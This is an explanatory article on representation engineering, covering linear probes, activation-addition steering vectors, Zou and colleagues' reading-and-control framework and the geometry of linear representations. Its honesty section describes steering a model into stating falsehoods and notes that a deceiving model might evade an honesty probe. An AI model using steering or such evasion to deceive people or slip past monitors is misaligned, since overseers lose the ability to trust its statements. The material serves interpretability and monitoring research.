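# Representation engineering: detecting a concept with a linear probe and inducing it by adding a vector

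## Hidden states, linear probes and activation addition

Representation engineering is a set of methods for monitoring and controlling a language model through the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into a reply. It does not require changing the model's input, as prompting does, or its weights, as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) does. A researcher records these numbers while the model processes text and looks for a pattern that goes with a concept, such as anger, honesty or weddings. The researcher can then detect the concept in new text by checking the model's numbers for the pattern, or add the pattern to those numbers, which should make the concept appear in the text the model generates next.

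The standard tools are a linear probe for detecting a concept and activation addition for inducing it. Each uses a single vector, which is a list of numbers. Understanding what the vector does requires knowing a little about how the model works inside.

### The hidden state

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers of the same design. GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and uses a vector of 1,600 numbers for each token.

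A layer does not replace the vector that it receives. It computes two new vectors and adds them on:

h after the layer = h before the layer + a + f

Here a is the output of attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and f is the output of a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. The vector h is the token's hidden state, which many papers call an "activation". In GPT-2-XL the last hidden state is therefore the token's starting vector plus 96 added vectors. The model compares that last state with a vector for every token in its vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities for the next token.

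Since h is a running sum, whatever one layer adds stays in it for the later layers unless another addition cancels it. An experimenter can also add an extra vector between two layers, and the rest of the model will process the total in the usual way, which activation addition depends on.

A dot product reduces a hidden state of 1,600 numbers to one score by multiplying it entry by entry with a second vector w and adding up the results. In a toy model with three numbers per token and w = (1, 0, 2), the hidden state (2, −1, 3) scores 2 + 0 + 6 = 8, while (2, −1, −3) scores 2 + 0 − 6 = −4. The entries of w determine which parts of the hidden state count, how much, and with which sign.

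Geometrically, w·h is the length of w times the length of h times the cosine of the angle between them, so the score measures how far h extends along w. Moving h at right angles to w doesn't change the score. A direction is a vector with its length ignored. For example, (1, 0, 2) and (10, 0, 20) have the same direction, and scoring with either one ranks any set of hidden states in the same order. If the hidden states of texts about weddings extend further along some direction than those of other texts, the dot product with that direction can be used as a wedding score.

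### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that scores a hidden state by w·h plus a constant b, and w is the probe direction. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether the hidden states at layer 20 carry the sentiment of film reviews. She collects reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative", runs each one through the model and saves the hidden state of its last token at that layer. The model stays frozen, meaning that nothing she does changes its weights. She then fits a logistic regression, which turns the score into a probability:

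p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training the probe means choosing w and b so that p is high for positive reviews and low for negative ones. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is the average over all reviews of −log p for positive reviews and −log(1 − p) for negative ones. This loss is convex in w and b, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

A linear probe's success on the reviews used to fit it means very little, because with 1,600 numbers per review it can separate as many as 1,601 reviews under almost any labelling, including a random one. The researcher therefore tests the probe on held-out reviews, which were not used for fitting. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores above a random one without it. With 100 positive and 100 negative held-out reviews there are 10,000 mixed pairs, and if the positive review scores higher in 9,200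 of them, the AUROC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the reviews, so it measures the direction of w and is unaffected by the length of w or the constant b.

The name and the method come from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. Its probes sorted inputs into many classes, using a formula that reduces to the logistic regression above when there are two. The paper reported classification error, where later work often reports AUROC. It compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. One of the networks was ResNet-50, an image model with a residual design like the transformer's running sum. The probes' error on ImageNet photographs fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 after the last block, dropping at nearly every step.

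That fall comes from a change in the form of the information, since no layer can add information about the photograph that was not already in the input. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and the same image file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains everything in the picture, but a person reading it could not recognize the lion in time to escape. A probe measures whether a concept is in a form that a single dot product can pick out.

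A long-standing objection to probes is that they can show that information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Alain and Bengio described probes as a way of asking whether information about some factor is "present". In one of their experiments, on a standard set of handwritten digits, a probe had an error of about 8% on the raw image but only 2% on the layers of an untrained network with random weights. Those layers happened to transform the pixels in a way that suited a linear classifier, and only the probe had learned anything about digits.

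A trained language model differs from a random one, but the same worry applies. Its hidden state may encode the sentiment of a review as a by-product of some other computation, without any later layer using it. Testing whether later layers use it requires intervening on the hidden state and checking whether the output changes.

### Activation addition

Activation addition is an intervention of this sort. It changes a model's behaviour while the model runs by replacing h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. In *Activation Addition*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed v from a single pair of prompts. Their central example uses "Love" and "Hate" and works as follows.

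1. Run the model on the prompt "Love" and record the hidden states that enter a chosen layer, say layer 6. Do the same for "Hate". If one prompt has fewer tokens than the other, pad it with spaces.
2. Subtract the second record from the first, which gives v = h(Love) − h(Hate).
3. Choose a strength α. Values between 3 and 15 were typical.
4. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as layer 6, add αv to the hidden states there, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

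The procedure involves no training and no labelled data apart from the two prompts. The subtraction matters because the hidden states for "Love" also reflect things unrelated to affection, many of which "Hate" shares. Turner and colleagues list adding "Love" alone, at layer 10 and strength 3, as one of the failures. The model still continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a string of insults.

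In this first version, v is strictly speaking a short sequence of vectors, one for each token of the steering prompts, and the method adds them at the first few tokens of the user's prompt. Many later methods use a set of texts on each side and add one vector at every token. The mean difference, written Δμ, is the average hidden state on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. "Love" minus "Hate" is the smallest case, with one text on each side.

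Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen". With the love vector, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". This vector worked best at layer 6, while a vector for conspiracy theories worked better at layer 23. Turner and colleagues also tried the love vector on Llama-1-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, at layer 6 and strength 5, and the steered text began "you are the best person in my life". The unsteered Llama text already contained "I love you" by its second sentence, so this comparison is weaker evidence than it seems.

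These are early results on models that are very small by 2026 standards, and the samples are selected. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they tried various prompt pairs, searched over layers and strengths, generated three completions for each demonstration and printed the most striking one. Some vectors did not carry over to Llama-1-13B, including one for anger and one meant to make the model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome.

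Counts of how often steering works are better evidence for activation addition than sample completions. In one test, the steering vector was GPT-2-XL's activations for the word "weddings" minus its activations for a blank. The vector was added at each of the model's 48 layers in turn, and the model generated 200 completions of "I went up to my friend and said" for each layer. At the best layer, more than 90% of the completions contained a wedding word, compared with about 2% without steering.

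They also checked whether the vector changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. Adding the wedding vector reduced perplexity to 0.875 of its normal value on sentences about weddings and 0.994 on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of every sentence had a similar effect on the wedding sentences (0.890) but raised perplexity on the others to 1.132. So adding the vector was not equivalent to adding the word to the prompt, and on this test it did less harm to predictions on unrelated text.

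The additions can be large. Turner and colleagues added a vector for anger minus calm at strength 10 that was nearly ten times as long as the hidden states, and by their rough estimate about 90% of the resulting state came from the vector rather than the prompt. In probably the most telling control in the paper, they added random vectors of the same size, and GPT-2-XL still produced coherent text with no particular slant. The anger in the text therefore came from the vector's direction rather than its size.

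Further testing gave less favorable results. In the version of their paper for the ICLR 2025 conference, Turner and colleagues added the love vector to Llama-3-8B's activations at layer 6 with strength 3. The share of negative film reviews that the model continued in a positive tone rose from 20% to 35%, but perplexity, measured with a second model to check fluency, rose from 18.5 to 29.3. The best competing method reached 46% without losing fluency. On prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.127 to 0.101. On posts from the forum /pol/, it fell only from 0.323 to 0.305, while perplexity rose from 19.3 to 48.0. The 2025 version accordingly drops an earlier claim to the best results in the field.

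In its original form, activation addition took little compute but controlled models only moderately well. It also provides evidence about a model's internals that a probe does not. Turner and colleagues argue that a successful addition shows that the model uses the information along a direction, because the later layers turned the change into different words. They caution that this establishes causality only "in the limited set of contexts examined".

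### The linear representation hypothesis

It is a little surprising that these methods work, since in most computer programs, as Turner and colleagues remark, adding numbers to loosely chosen places in memory would produce garbage. Their explanation is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in the space of hidden states. Most of the field shares some version of this explanation.

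The idea is older than the transformer and comes from work on word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that a program learns for a word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. In 2013 researchers noticed that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same vector as the step from "king" to "queen", so one direction can represent gender. "Love" minus "Hate" is the same sort of subtraction, but it uses hidden states inside a working model instead of fixed word vectors.

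The arithmetic works less consistently than the famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014. GloVe had a reported accuracy of 75% on analogy questions of the form "a is to b as c is to what?", but the same vectors scored under 30% on BATS, a larger benchmark from 2016. Whether one finds a clear direction depends a good deal on which relations one tests.

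For hidden states, the hypothesis has a strong and a weak form, a distinction Lee and colleagues take from a 2024 analysis by Smith. The strong form is that directions represent all the features a network uses, and the weak form is that they represent some of them. One good counterexample is enough to refute the strong form, and researchers have found several, such as the days of the week, whose representations lie on a circle.

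The weak form is much harder to refute because it predicts less. Lee and colleagues point out that finding a direction for one concept in one model doesn't guarantee that there is one for another concept, or for the same concept in another model. The result can even depend on how the concept is worded. They describe a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black pieces from white ones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes trained to tell the player's own pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. The model held the information about the board in both cases, but only the distinction between own and opponent's pieces matched a direction.

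For a fixed vector v to work on many different prompts, activation addition also needs the concept's direction to stay much the same across them. Turner and colleagues explicitly assume that a love–hate direction is approximately constant across a broad class of inputs.

Even where a concept has a steady direction, the hypothesis combines two claims that can be tested separately. One is that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the other is that adding a vector can change it. Lee and colleagues credit Park and co-authors with setting these claims side by side. The second does not obviously follow from the first. Fitting a probe means searching for the vector w that best sorts labelled hidden states, without running the remaining layers to see what text would result. Adding αw to a hidden state raises the probe's score by α times w·w, but that follows from the probe's formula and doesn't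 show how the later layers will respond, which determines the next word.

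## How representation engineering joins reading and control

*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) named the field and divided it into representation reading, which detects a concept in the hidden states, and representation control, which induces it. Linear probes and activation addition already existed, and the new aim was to study them together by extracting a direction, measuring how well it detects the concept, then shifting the hidden state along it to see whether the output changes.

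The approach borrows from a debate in neuroscience, where one school explains thought through single neurons and their connections, and another through patterns of activity across large populations of neurons. Research on language models had mostly followed the first school by tracing small circuits inside the network. Zou and colleagues argue that circuit tracing works for simple mechanisms but works poorly for something like honesty, so they study the whole hidden state.

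### Linear artificial tomography

Representation engineering's standard reading method is linear artificial tomography, a name that alludes to brain scanning. It produces one direction per layer, called the reading vector, in three steps.

To study a concept, the researcher first places each text in a prompt template that asks about it. For happiness, the template is "Consider the amount of happiness in the following", then the text, then "The amount of happiness is". This makes the model judge happiness at a known place in the prompt. When Zou and colleagues supplied pleasant and unpleasant scenarios without the template, accuracy fell sharply. For something that the model does, such as lying, they instead use two instructions, only one of which calls for the behaviour, and follow both with the same reply.

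The second step is to collect hidden states. For a concept, the researcher by default records the hidden state at the last token of the template, where the model is about to predict the amount of the concept. For a behaviour, the researcher cuts the reply off after each token and records the hidden state at the last remaining token, because the model has to follow the instruction at every token it writes.

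The choice of token can affect accuracy. In one test, Zou and colleagues added a sentence in which the user guessed how truthful an answer was. With LLaMA-2-Chat-7B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, accuracy at the last token fell from 53.9% to 37.9%. At the middle token of the word "truthfulness", it changed little, from 52.4% to 51.8%. The 70-billion-parameter version didn't show this difference clearly.

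In the third step, the researcher groups the hidden states in pairs, subtracts one member of each pair from the other and scales every difference to the same length. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the reading vector v, the unit vector along which these differences vary most. Between 5 and 128 pairs are usually enough.

The subtraction serves the same purpose as in activation addition, so pairs that differ only in the concept work best. For behaviours, the method also reverses the sign of every other difference. PCA starts by subtracting the average of its data, so if all the differences pointed from "dishonest" to "honest", it would remove the part they share. Alternating the signs brings the average close to zero, so the shared part remains as variation that PCA can find.

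For concepts, Zou and colleagues often pair texts at random, without labels. A short calculation shows when this should work. Suppose that half the texts have the concept, that the two groups' average hidden states differ by Δμ, and that texts within a group vary around their average according to the within-class covariance Σ_W. Two random texts differ in the concept half the time. Leaving aside the scaling, the variance of their differences along a unit vector u is therefore

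½(u·Δμ)² + 2uᵀΣ_W u

The first term pulls PCA towards the concept, and the second pulls it towards anything else that varies. Suppose Δμ has length 2, the variance within each group along Δμ is 1, and the variance along a perpendicular direction that tracks text length is 3. The total is then 2 + 2 = 4 along Δμ and 0 + 6 = 6 along the other direction, so PCA would return the direction that tracks text length.

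Zou and colleagues saw something like this happen when they used few examples. A small fraction of runs were much less accurate than average because the sampled texts happened to vary in some superficial feature. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that the direction of highest variance need not be the one that separates positive from negative examples. Their warning appears in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, a survey of more than 130 papers.

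The procedure is only partly unsupervised, although Zou and colleagues call it unsupervised. PCA does not distinguish v from −v, since both capture the same variance, so they use labels to decide which direction represents "more happiness". They also use a few labelled examples to choose the layer. The score for a new text is the dot product of v with the text's hidden state, so the reading vector is a linear probe with an unusual way of choosing w. On five datasets, accuracy ranged from 72.5% for power to 92.6% for probability.

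### Three ways to use the vector for control

Zou and colleagues describe three operations that apply v to the hidden state h. Each can include a strength such as α, which the formulas omit.

- Add or subtract the vector: h ± v. This is activation addition, and it pushes every hidden state by the same amount.
- Add the vector with the sign of the current reading: h + sign(h·v)v. This amplifies whatever is already there.
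- Remove the component along the vector: h − (h·v/‖v‖²)v. This leaves a hidden state at right angles to v.

In the toy model from the previous section, with v = (1, 0, 2), the hidden state (2, −1, 3) has a reading of 8 and (2, −1, −3) has a reading of −4. The squared length of v is 5, so adding v once raises any reading by 5.

| Operation | Reading that starts at 8 | Reading that starts at −4 |
|---|---|---|
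| Add v | 13 | 1 |
| Subtract v | 3 | −9 |
| Add v with the sign of the reading | 13 | −9 |
| Remove the component along v | 0 | 0 |

Only the last two operations depend on the current reading, which later methods use to decide when to steer. Both assume that a dot product of zero is neutral. When Zou and colleagues use v for detection, they first normalise the hidden states with values from the original data, but the formulas for control use the raw dot product. If all of a model's hidden states have a positive dot product with v, the second operation is the same as adding v for every text.

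### Honesty, read and then changed

"Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency" uses honesty as its main example of combining reading and control. The paper distinguishes honesty from truthfulness, which means avoiding false statements. An honest model asserts what it internally represents as true, so it can still be wrong.

To extract the reading vector, they took true statements from an existing dataset and presented each one twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world and once after the same instruction with "dishonest" in place of "honest". The vector distinguished the two conditions on held-out examples with over 90% accuracy.

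This result is narrower than lie detection because the statements are true in both conditions, so the vector separates two instructions. Wehner and colleagues raise a related worry about prompts of this kind. If a model were trying to deceive its user, an instruction to be honest might activate a representation of "The human wants me to be honest" rather than a representation of the model's own honesty.

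Zou and colleagues tested the vector on replies where nobody had told the model to lie. They built a detector by summing the negated honesty scores over 20 middle layers at each token. In one scenario, a student who has thrown out the teacher's gradebook must report a grade, which was in fact a D-. The model correctly reported the D-, though it had assigned 39.8% probability to "D" and 37.3% to "C". When the prompt added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+ and the detector's score rose.

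The score also rose on the words "say that I did better" in a sentence where the reply recommended honesty. The direction seems to respond to the topic of lying as well as to actual lies. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that this complicates lie detection and leave a full evaluation to later work.

To control the model's honesty, Zou and colleagues added the honesty reading vectors to its hidden states or subtracted them. The unsteered model named Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain. After subtraction, it wrote that the highest mountain is in the United States. When the model was prompted to lie, adding the vectors restored the right answer. Zou and colleagues report that adding the vectors produced honest statements in all cases, but they support this with examples like these rather than a success rate.

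The experiment rules out the possibility that the direction is a by-product that later layers ignore, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. If v encoded the instruction to be honest, subtracting it would have much the same effect as the "dishonest" prompt, and the output would look the same.

### TruthfulQA

A larger test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its MC1 format, each question has several answers, only one of them correct, and the model's choice is the answer it gives the highest probability. To get a steering vector, Zou and colleagues contrasted the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". They extracted the reading vectors from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and replies, so that no information from TruthfulQA could leak into the vectors.

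*Representation Engineering: A Top-Down Approach to AI Transparency* compares the reading vector with a contrast vector, which is computed afresh for each input. The model processes the same question and answer under two contrasting instructions, and the difference between the hidden states becomes the steering vector for that input. Because changing an early layer affects the later ones, the method applies the vectors layer by layer and recomputes the difference each time. This takes more than three times the usual computation. To avoid this, the paper also introduces LoRRA, which trains small additions to the model's attention weights to imitate the contrast vector's effect.

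| Method of control | LLaMA-2-Chat-7B | LLaMA-2-Chat-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 35.9% |
| Variant of activation addition | 33.7% | 38.8% |
| Reading vector | 34.1% | 42.4% |
| LoRRA | 42.3% | 47.5% |
| Contrast vector | 47.9% | 54.0% |

The reading vector raised accuracy by 3.1 points on the smaller model and 6.5 on the larger one, while the contrast vector raised it by 16.9 and 18.1 points. Zou and colleagues had expected a fixed vector to be weaker because it pushes the hidden state in the same direction for every question. But the result also weakens the case for treating reading and control as one method, because nobody had used the best controller in the comparison, the contrast vector, as a detector. A contrast vector is specific to a single input and is used only to steer.

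The same models' reading accuracies on TruthfulQA are much higher than these figures. Zou and colleagues scored each answer by its dot product with a truthfulness vector and chose the highest-scoring one. This gave an accuracy of 55.0 to 58.9% on the 7B model, depending on the source of the vector, and 49.6 to 54.2% on the 13B model. If the two sets of figures are comparable, a direction seems to detect true answers far better than it induces them.

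The reading and steering results are not directly comparable. The reading accuracies come from vectors for truthfulness as a concept, which Zou and colleagues extracted from question-and-answer pairs with a template about the truthfulness of an answer. The steering vectors come from Alpaca replies with a pair of instructions. The reading method scores answers by dot products, while the steering method uses the probability of the answer text. Measuring the gap properly would require the same vector for both reading and steering.

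Zou and colleagues attribute the gap between the reading accuracies and the unsteered ones largely to dishonesty, meaning that the model internally represents the right answer but gives another. A simpler baseline of theirs makes this less certain. They asked the model to rate the truthfulness of each answer on a seven-step scale from "very low" to "very high", and weighted the ratings by their probabilities. The 13B model then reached 50.3%, about as high as with the reading vectors. At least for that model, part of the gap may come from the standard scoring, which favors answers that are likely text. The 7B model reached only 32.2% this way, so its hidden states did provide information that asking for a rating did not.

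These results are dated, since LLaMA-2 is from 2023. The scores show how the methods compared on those models, but they don't establish how well the methods would work on the models of 2026.

### Four tests for a direction

High accuracy on held-out text is the weakest of four kinds of evidence that Zou and colleagues propose for a direction.

- Correlation: does the reading predict the concept, both on texts like the original ones and on different texts?
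- Manipulation: does strengthening or suppressing the direction change behaviour, compared with leaving it alone? This is evidence of a causal effect.
- Termination: does performance drop when the researcher removes the direction? If so, the model needs it. Neuroscientists reason in the same way about brain lesions.
- Recovery: after complete removal of the concept, does restoring the direction bring the performance back? If so, the direction is sufficient. The model here is the rescue experiment in genetics, where a researcher disables a gene and puts it back.

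A direction can pass some of these tests and fail others. Zou and colleagues showed this for utility, meaning roughly how pleasant a situation is for the person in it. They used pairs of short scenarios in which one was better than the other, and extracted directions from LLaMA-2-Chat-13B in five ways:

- the hidden state for "Love" minus the one for "Hate";
- PCA on texts without labels;
- K-means clustering, which sorts unlabelled hidden states into two groups, followed by subtracting one group's centre from the other's;
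- the mean difference between labelled groups;
- the weights of a logistic regression, which is the ordinary linear probe.

The correlation test measured how accurately each direction classified the test scenarios. The manipulation test cut 250 scenarios off in the middle and had the model continue each one for 40 tokens, once with the direction added and once with it subtracted. A separate sentiment model scored both continuations, and the direction got a point if the version with addition came out more positive. A useless direction would score about 50%. The termination test removed the component along each direction and measured the drop in accuracy. No recovery test was reported.

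Logistic regression was the most accurate of the five detectors, but adding or subtracting its direction changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The "Love" minus "Hate" direction did well at both detection and steering, but removing that direction caused no noticeable drop, which suggests that the model also carries the information along other directions. PCA and K-means had clear effects in all three tests, and the mean difference did best overall.

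This result covers one concept in one model, and a sentiment score is a rough stand-in for utility, since a cheerful text can describe a bad outcome. The methods might well rank differently for other concepts or models. The logistic regression result is harder to dismiss, because one clear case is enough to show that accurate detection does not guarantee control.

Zou and colleagues conclude that "what is effective for reading representations may not necessarily enable controlling them." They take the contrast vector as a sign that control may need its own methods. They also conclude that a reading method deserves more trust if its directions can steer the model as well as detect the concept, because steering provides causal evidence.

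### How later surveys define the two halves

By 2025 the field had two surveys, which define reading slightly differently. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the original terms. Representation reading locates and extracts a representation from the network, and representation control uses that knowledge to steer the model towards some outcome.

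Wehner and colleagues define representation engineering as manipulating a model's representations to control its behaviour with regard to a concept. The first part, representation identification, takes a model and a set of texts and returns a "concept operator", usually a vector. The second part, representation control, feeds the operator into a steering function that changes the model's hidden states or weights.

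Under this definition, the step that finds a vector need not detect a concept. Some of the methods that Wehner and colleagues include use output optimisation, in which a training algorithm adjusts the vector until adding it makes the desired replies more likely. These methods need not test whether the vector can also tell honest text from dishonest text. A linear probe that only monitors a model counts as a related technique, since it isn't meant to control behaviour. The survey's pipeline therefore runs from finding a vector to using it, and whether the same vector both detects and induces a concept has to be tested each time.

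Wehner and colleagues count 17 successes and one failure in published experiments on steering truthfulness, and 16 successes and no failures for toxicity. They caution that researchers are less likely to publish failures, and that neutral evaluations often find concepts that the same methods cannot steer. Only 35% of the papers report how steering affected the model's general abilities. Most of the experiments use models with 3 to 10 billion parameters.

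To address these gaps, they ask the field for a common benchmark, tests on text unlike the data that produced the vector, and measurements of the damage to the model's other abilities. They also ask researchers to publish null results, report how much the effect varies from one input to the next, and test larger models.

Bartoszcze and colleagues are more concerned with the form of the test. They cite work in which a steering method succeeded on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to write freely, with the same prompts and vectors. The TruthfulQA results of Zou and colleagues are multiple-choice results, so they don't show how much the steered models' own answers would have improved. Papers are also hard to compare because researchers differ in how many texts they use, which token and layers they choose, and how strongly they steer. Most find these settings by trial and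 error. Bartoszcze and colleagues therefore also ask for a theory that explains why interventions work and predicts which settings to use.

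## Why a direction that detects a concept can also induce it

Zou and colleagues compared five directions for utility. The logistic regression probe detected utility best but barely steered the model, while the "Love" minus "Hate" direction both detected utility and steered the model. So there should be a reason why directions that detect a concept can often induce it too, and a condition under which they can't.

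Part of the link between detecting and inducing a concept is trivial, because adding the probe direction w to a hidden state always raises the probe's own score. Adding αv changes the score by α(w·v), so any vector with a positive dot product with w also raises it, and half of all directions meet that condition. With w = (1, 0, 2), the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 50, 1) both raise the score by 1. The later layers would presumably respond to these two vectors differently, but the probe's score can't be used to choose between them.

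### Writing and reading along a direction

Getting from the score to the model's behaviour takes an assumption about the model. Suppose that at some layer the hidden state for every text has the form

h = c·v + r

where c is the amount of the concept in the text, v is the same vector for all texts, and r contains everything else and doesn't depend on c. Adding αv gives (c + α)v + r. This is the hidden state the model would have computed for a text with more of the concept and no other difference. The later layers work from the hidden state, so at this token they treat the imitation exactly like the real thing. The other tokens can still give it away, since attention also draws on their hidden states.

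Detection follows from the same assumption. The score w·h equals c(w·v) + w·r, which rises with c for any w that has a positive dot product with v. For a good w, w·r also varies little. The vectors w and v need not be the same.

It also helps if the later layers use the concept linearly, by taking dot products with the hidden state h. Adding αv to h then changes the value of u·h by α(u·v), which is proportional to α and the same in every context. Without this linearity, it would be hard to predict the effect of the very large additions that steering often uses, because no ordinary text produces such hidden states.

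Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, give an architectural reason to expect models to read features linearly. Attention moves information between tokens by multiplying hidden states by fixed matrices, and the model's final step is also a matrix multiplication. They prove that if such a linear map can recover a feature in every context, the part of the hidden state that carries the feature lies in the same subspace in every context. This follows largely from the assumption, because if w·h recovers the feature from a hidden state h, the part of h at right angles to w can't affect that readout. The theorem doesn't identify which concepts a model reads in this way.

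Their experiment is more informative. They trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, but replaced the usual linear output step with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy on validation data, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. So hidden states read by a nonlinear network can have linear structure, but they don't need it. The feed-forward networks inside an ordinary transformer are also nonlinear, though each one starts with a matrix multiplication.

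Saurez and colleagues also predict that the hidden state for a word such as "France" should point the same way as the hidden states for phrases such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The single word "weddings" can supply a usable wedding vector only if something like this is true. In LLaMA-3-8B, the phrases were on average closer to their own word than to the other words in 86.0 to 97.6% of attention heads, depending on the set of concepts. This is weak evidence for the prediction, because a phrase can be closer to its own word than to the others without pointing in nearly the same direction.

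### The output layer, where the link is exact

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out the relation between probes and steering vectors at the very end of the model. The model stores an output vector g for each word in its vocabulary (strictly, for each token). If h is the last hidden state, the probability of a word is proportional to e^(h·g). The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are therefore

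log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h·(g(queen) − g(king))

The right-hand side is a linear probe with w = g(queen) − g(king). It needs no training, and it can't be wrong about the model's next-word prediction because the model uses the same formula to make that prediction.

That gives a probe for one pair of words, but a probe for the concept male→female requires the differences "queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man" and so on to all point the same way. If they do, a single direction w gives the log-odds for every such pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. Park and colleagues regard this as an ideal probe. If French text were mostly about men, a probe trained to detect French could also learn to respond to men, but the difference between a French word and its English translation doesn't contain that correlation.

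A steering vector has a harder job. It should raise the odds of "queen" against "king" without changing the odds of "roi" against "king". Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays put. Male→female and English→French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English→French and English→Russian are not, because a word can't make both changes at once. If w_W is the probe for the target concept W, the steering vector v has to satisfy

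v·w_W > 0, and v·w_Z = 0 for every concept Z that is separable from W.

Because the log-odds are linear in h, adding αv then changes the log-odds of W in proportion to α and leaves those of Z unchanged. The probe direction w_W always meets the first condition but often fails the second.

A toy model has two numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of four words. The probe for W (male→female) is (1, 0), and the probe for Z (English→French) is (0.6, 0.8). The hidden state starts at (0, 0), so each word has a probability of 25%.

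| Word | Output vector | Probability after adding (1, 0) | Probability after adding (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 9.5% | 13.4% |
| queen | (1, 0) | 25.9% | 36.6% |
| roi | (0.6, 0.8) | 17.4% | 13.4% |
| reine | (1.6, 0.8) | 47.2% | 36.6% |

Adding the probe (1, 0) raises the score for W by 1 and the score for Z by 0.6. The share of feminine words rises from 50% to 73%, and the share of French words rises from 50% to 65%. Adding (1, −0.75) also raises the score for W by 1, but it changes the score for Z by 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the feminine share again rises to 73% while the French share stays at 50%. This second vector, which changes the feminine share without changing the French share, is at an angle of about 37 degrees to the probe.

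### The causal inner product

With two numbers and two concepts, the conditions determine the direction of v completely. LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 numbers per hidden state, so the same approach would require probes for 4,095 other concepts, all separable from the target, and nobody has a list of such concepts. Park and colleagues avoid this requirement by using a different inner product.

An inner product is a generalised dot product, ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, where M is a symmetric matrix that makes ⟨a, a⟩ positive for every nonzero a. The ordinary dot product has M equal to the identity matrix. A causal inner product gives zero for the probes of any two separable concepts. Given such an M, the steering vector for a concept W with probe w_W is v = M w_W. If Z is a concept separable from W, the dot product of v with its probe w_Z is w_WᵀM w_Z, which is zero by definition. The dot product of v with w_W is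 positive.

To find M, Park and colleagues assume that separable concepts are unrelated across the vocabulary. Learning that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. (In running text the two might well be correlated.) This narrows M down to a family of matrices, from which they choose the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors:

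v = Cov(g)⁻¹ w_W

They acknowledge that they have no principle for preferring this member of the family. In the four-word example, the formula finds the direction of the clean steering vector exactly, without using the probe for French. The covariance matrix has rows (0.34, 0.12) and (0.12, 0.16), and its inverse has rows (4, −3) and (−3, 8.5). Multiplying the inverse by (1, 0) gives (4, −3), which is four times the clean steering vector (1, −0.75).

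Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, including verb forms, plurals, and pairs of languages. For 26 of them, all except thing→part, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words did. The French→Spanish direction also separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, which the male→female direction could not do.

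The steering experiment added the male→female vector to the last hidden state of contexts such as "Long live the". Before the vector was added, lowercase "king" was the most likely next word. At strength 0.2, "queen" replaced it, and at 0.3, "king" was no longer in the top five. As the strength increased, the odds of "queen" against "king" rose steadily, while the odds of "King" against "king" barely changed.

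The rise was guaranteed, because at the last layer it follows from the sign of a dot product. The informative result is that the capitalisation odds stayed the same. Because no layers remain to process the change, this result is about the word vectors.

The method also applies to a limited range of concepts. Nguyen and Leng (2025) object in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that a concept such as truthfulness has no pair of words to subtract. No single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. Even "king" and "queen" are ambiguous, since they are also neighbouring playing cards. Nguyen and Leng return to contrasting prompts, scale each difference in hidden states to a standard length, and add the differences up. The result is close to the mean difference, but it loses the exact link to the output probabilities.

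### Why "the same direction" needs an inner product

Converting between a probe and a steering vector requires a matrix because the two transform differently when the coordinates change, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length.

Suppose an engineer makes the second number in each of a model's hidden states ten times as large, and adjusts the weights that use it so that every output stays the same. A steering vector (1, 1) must become (1, 10) to have the same effect. A probe (1, 1) must become (1, 0.1) to give the same scores. The two vectors were identical before the change, but the cosine of the angle between them is now about 0.2.

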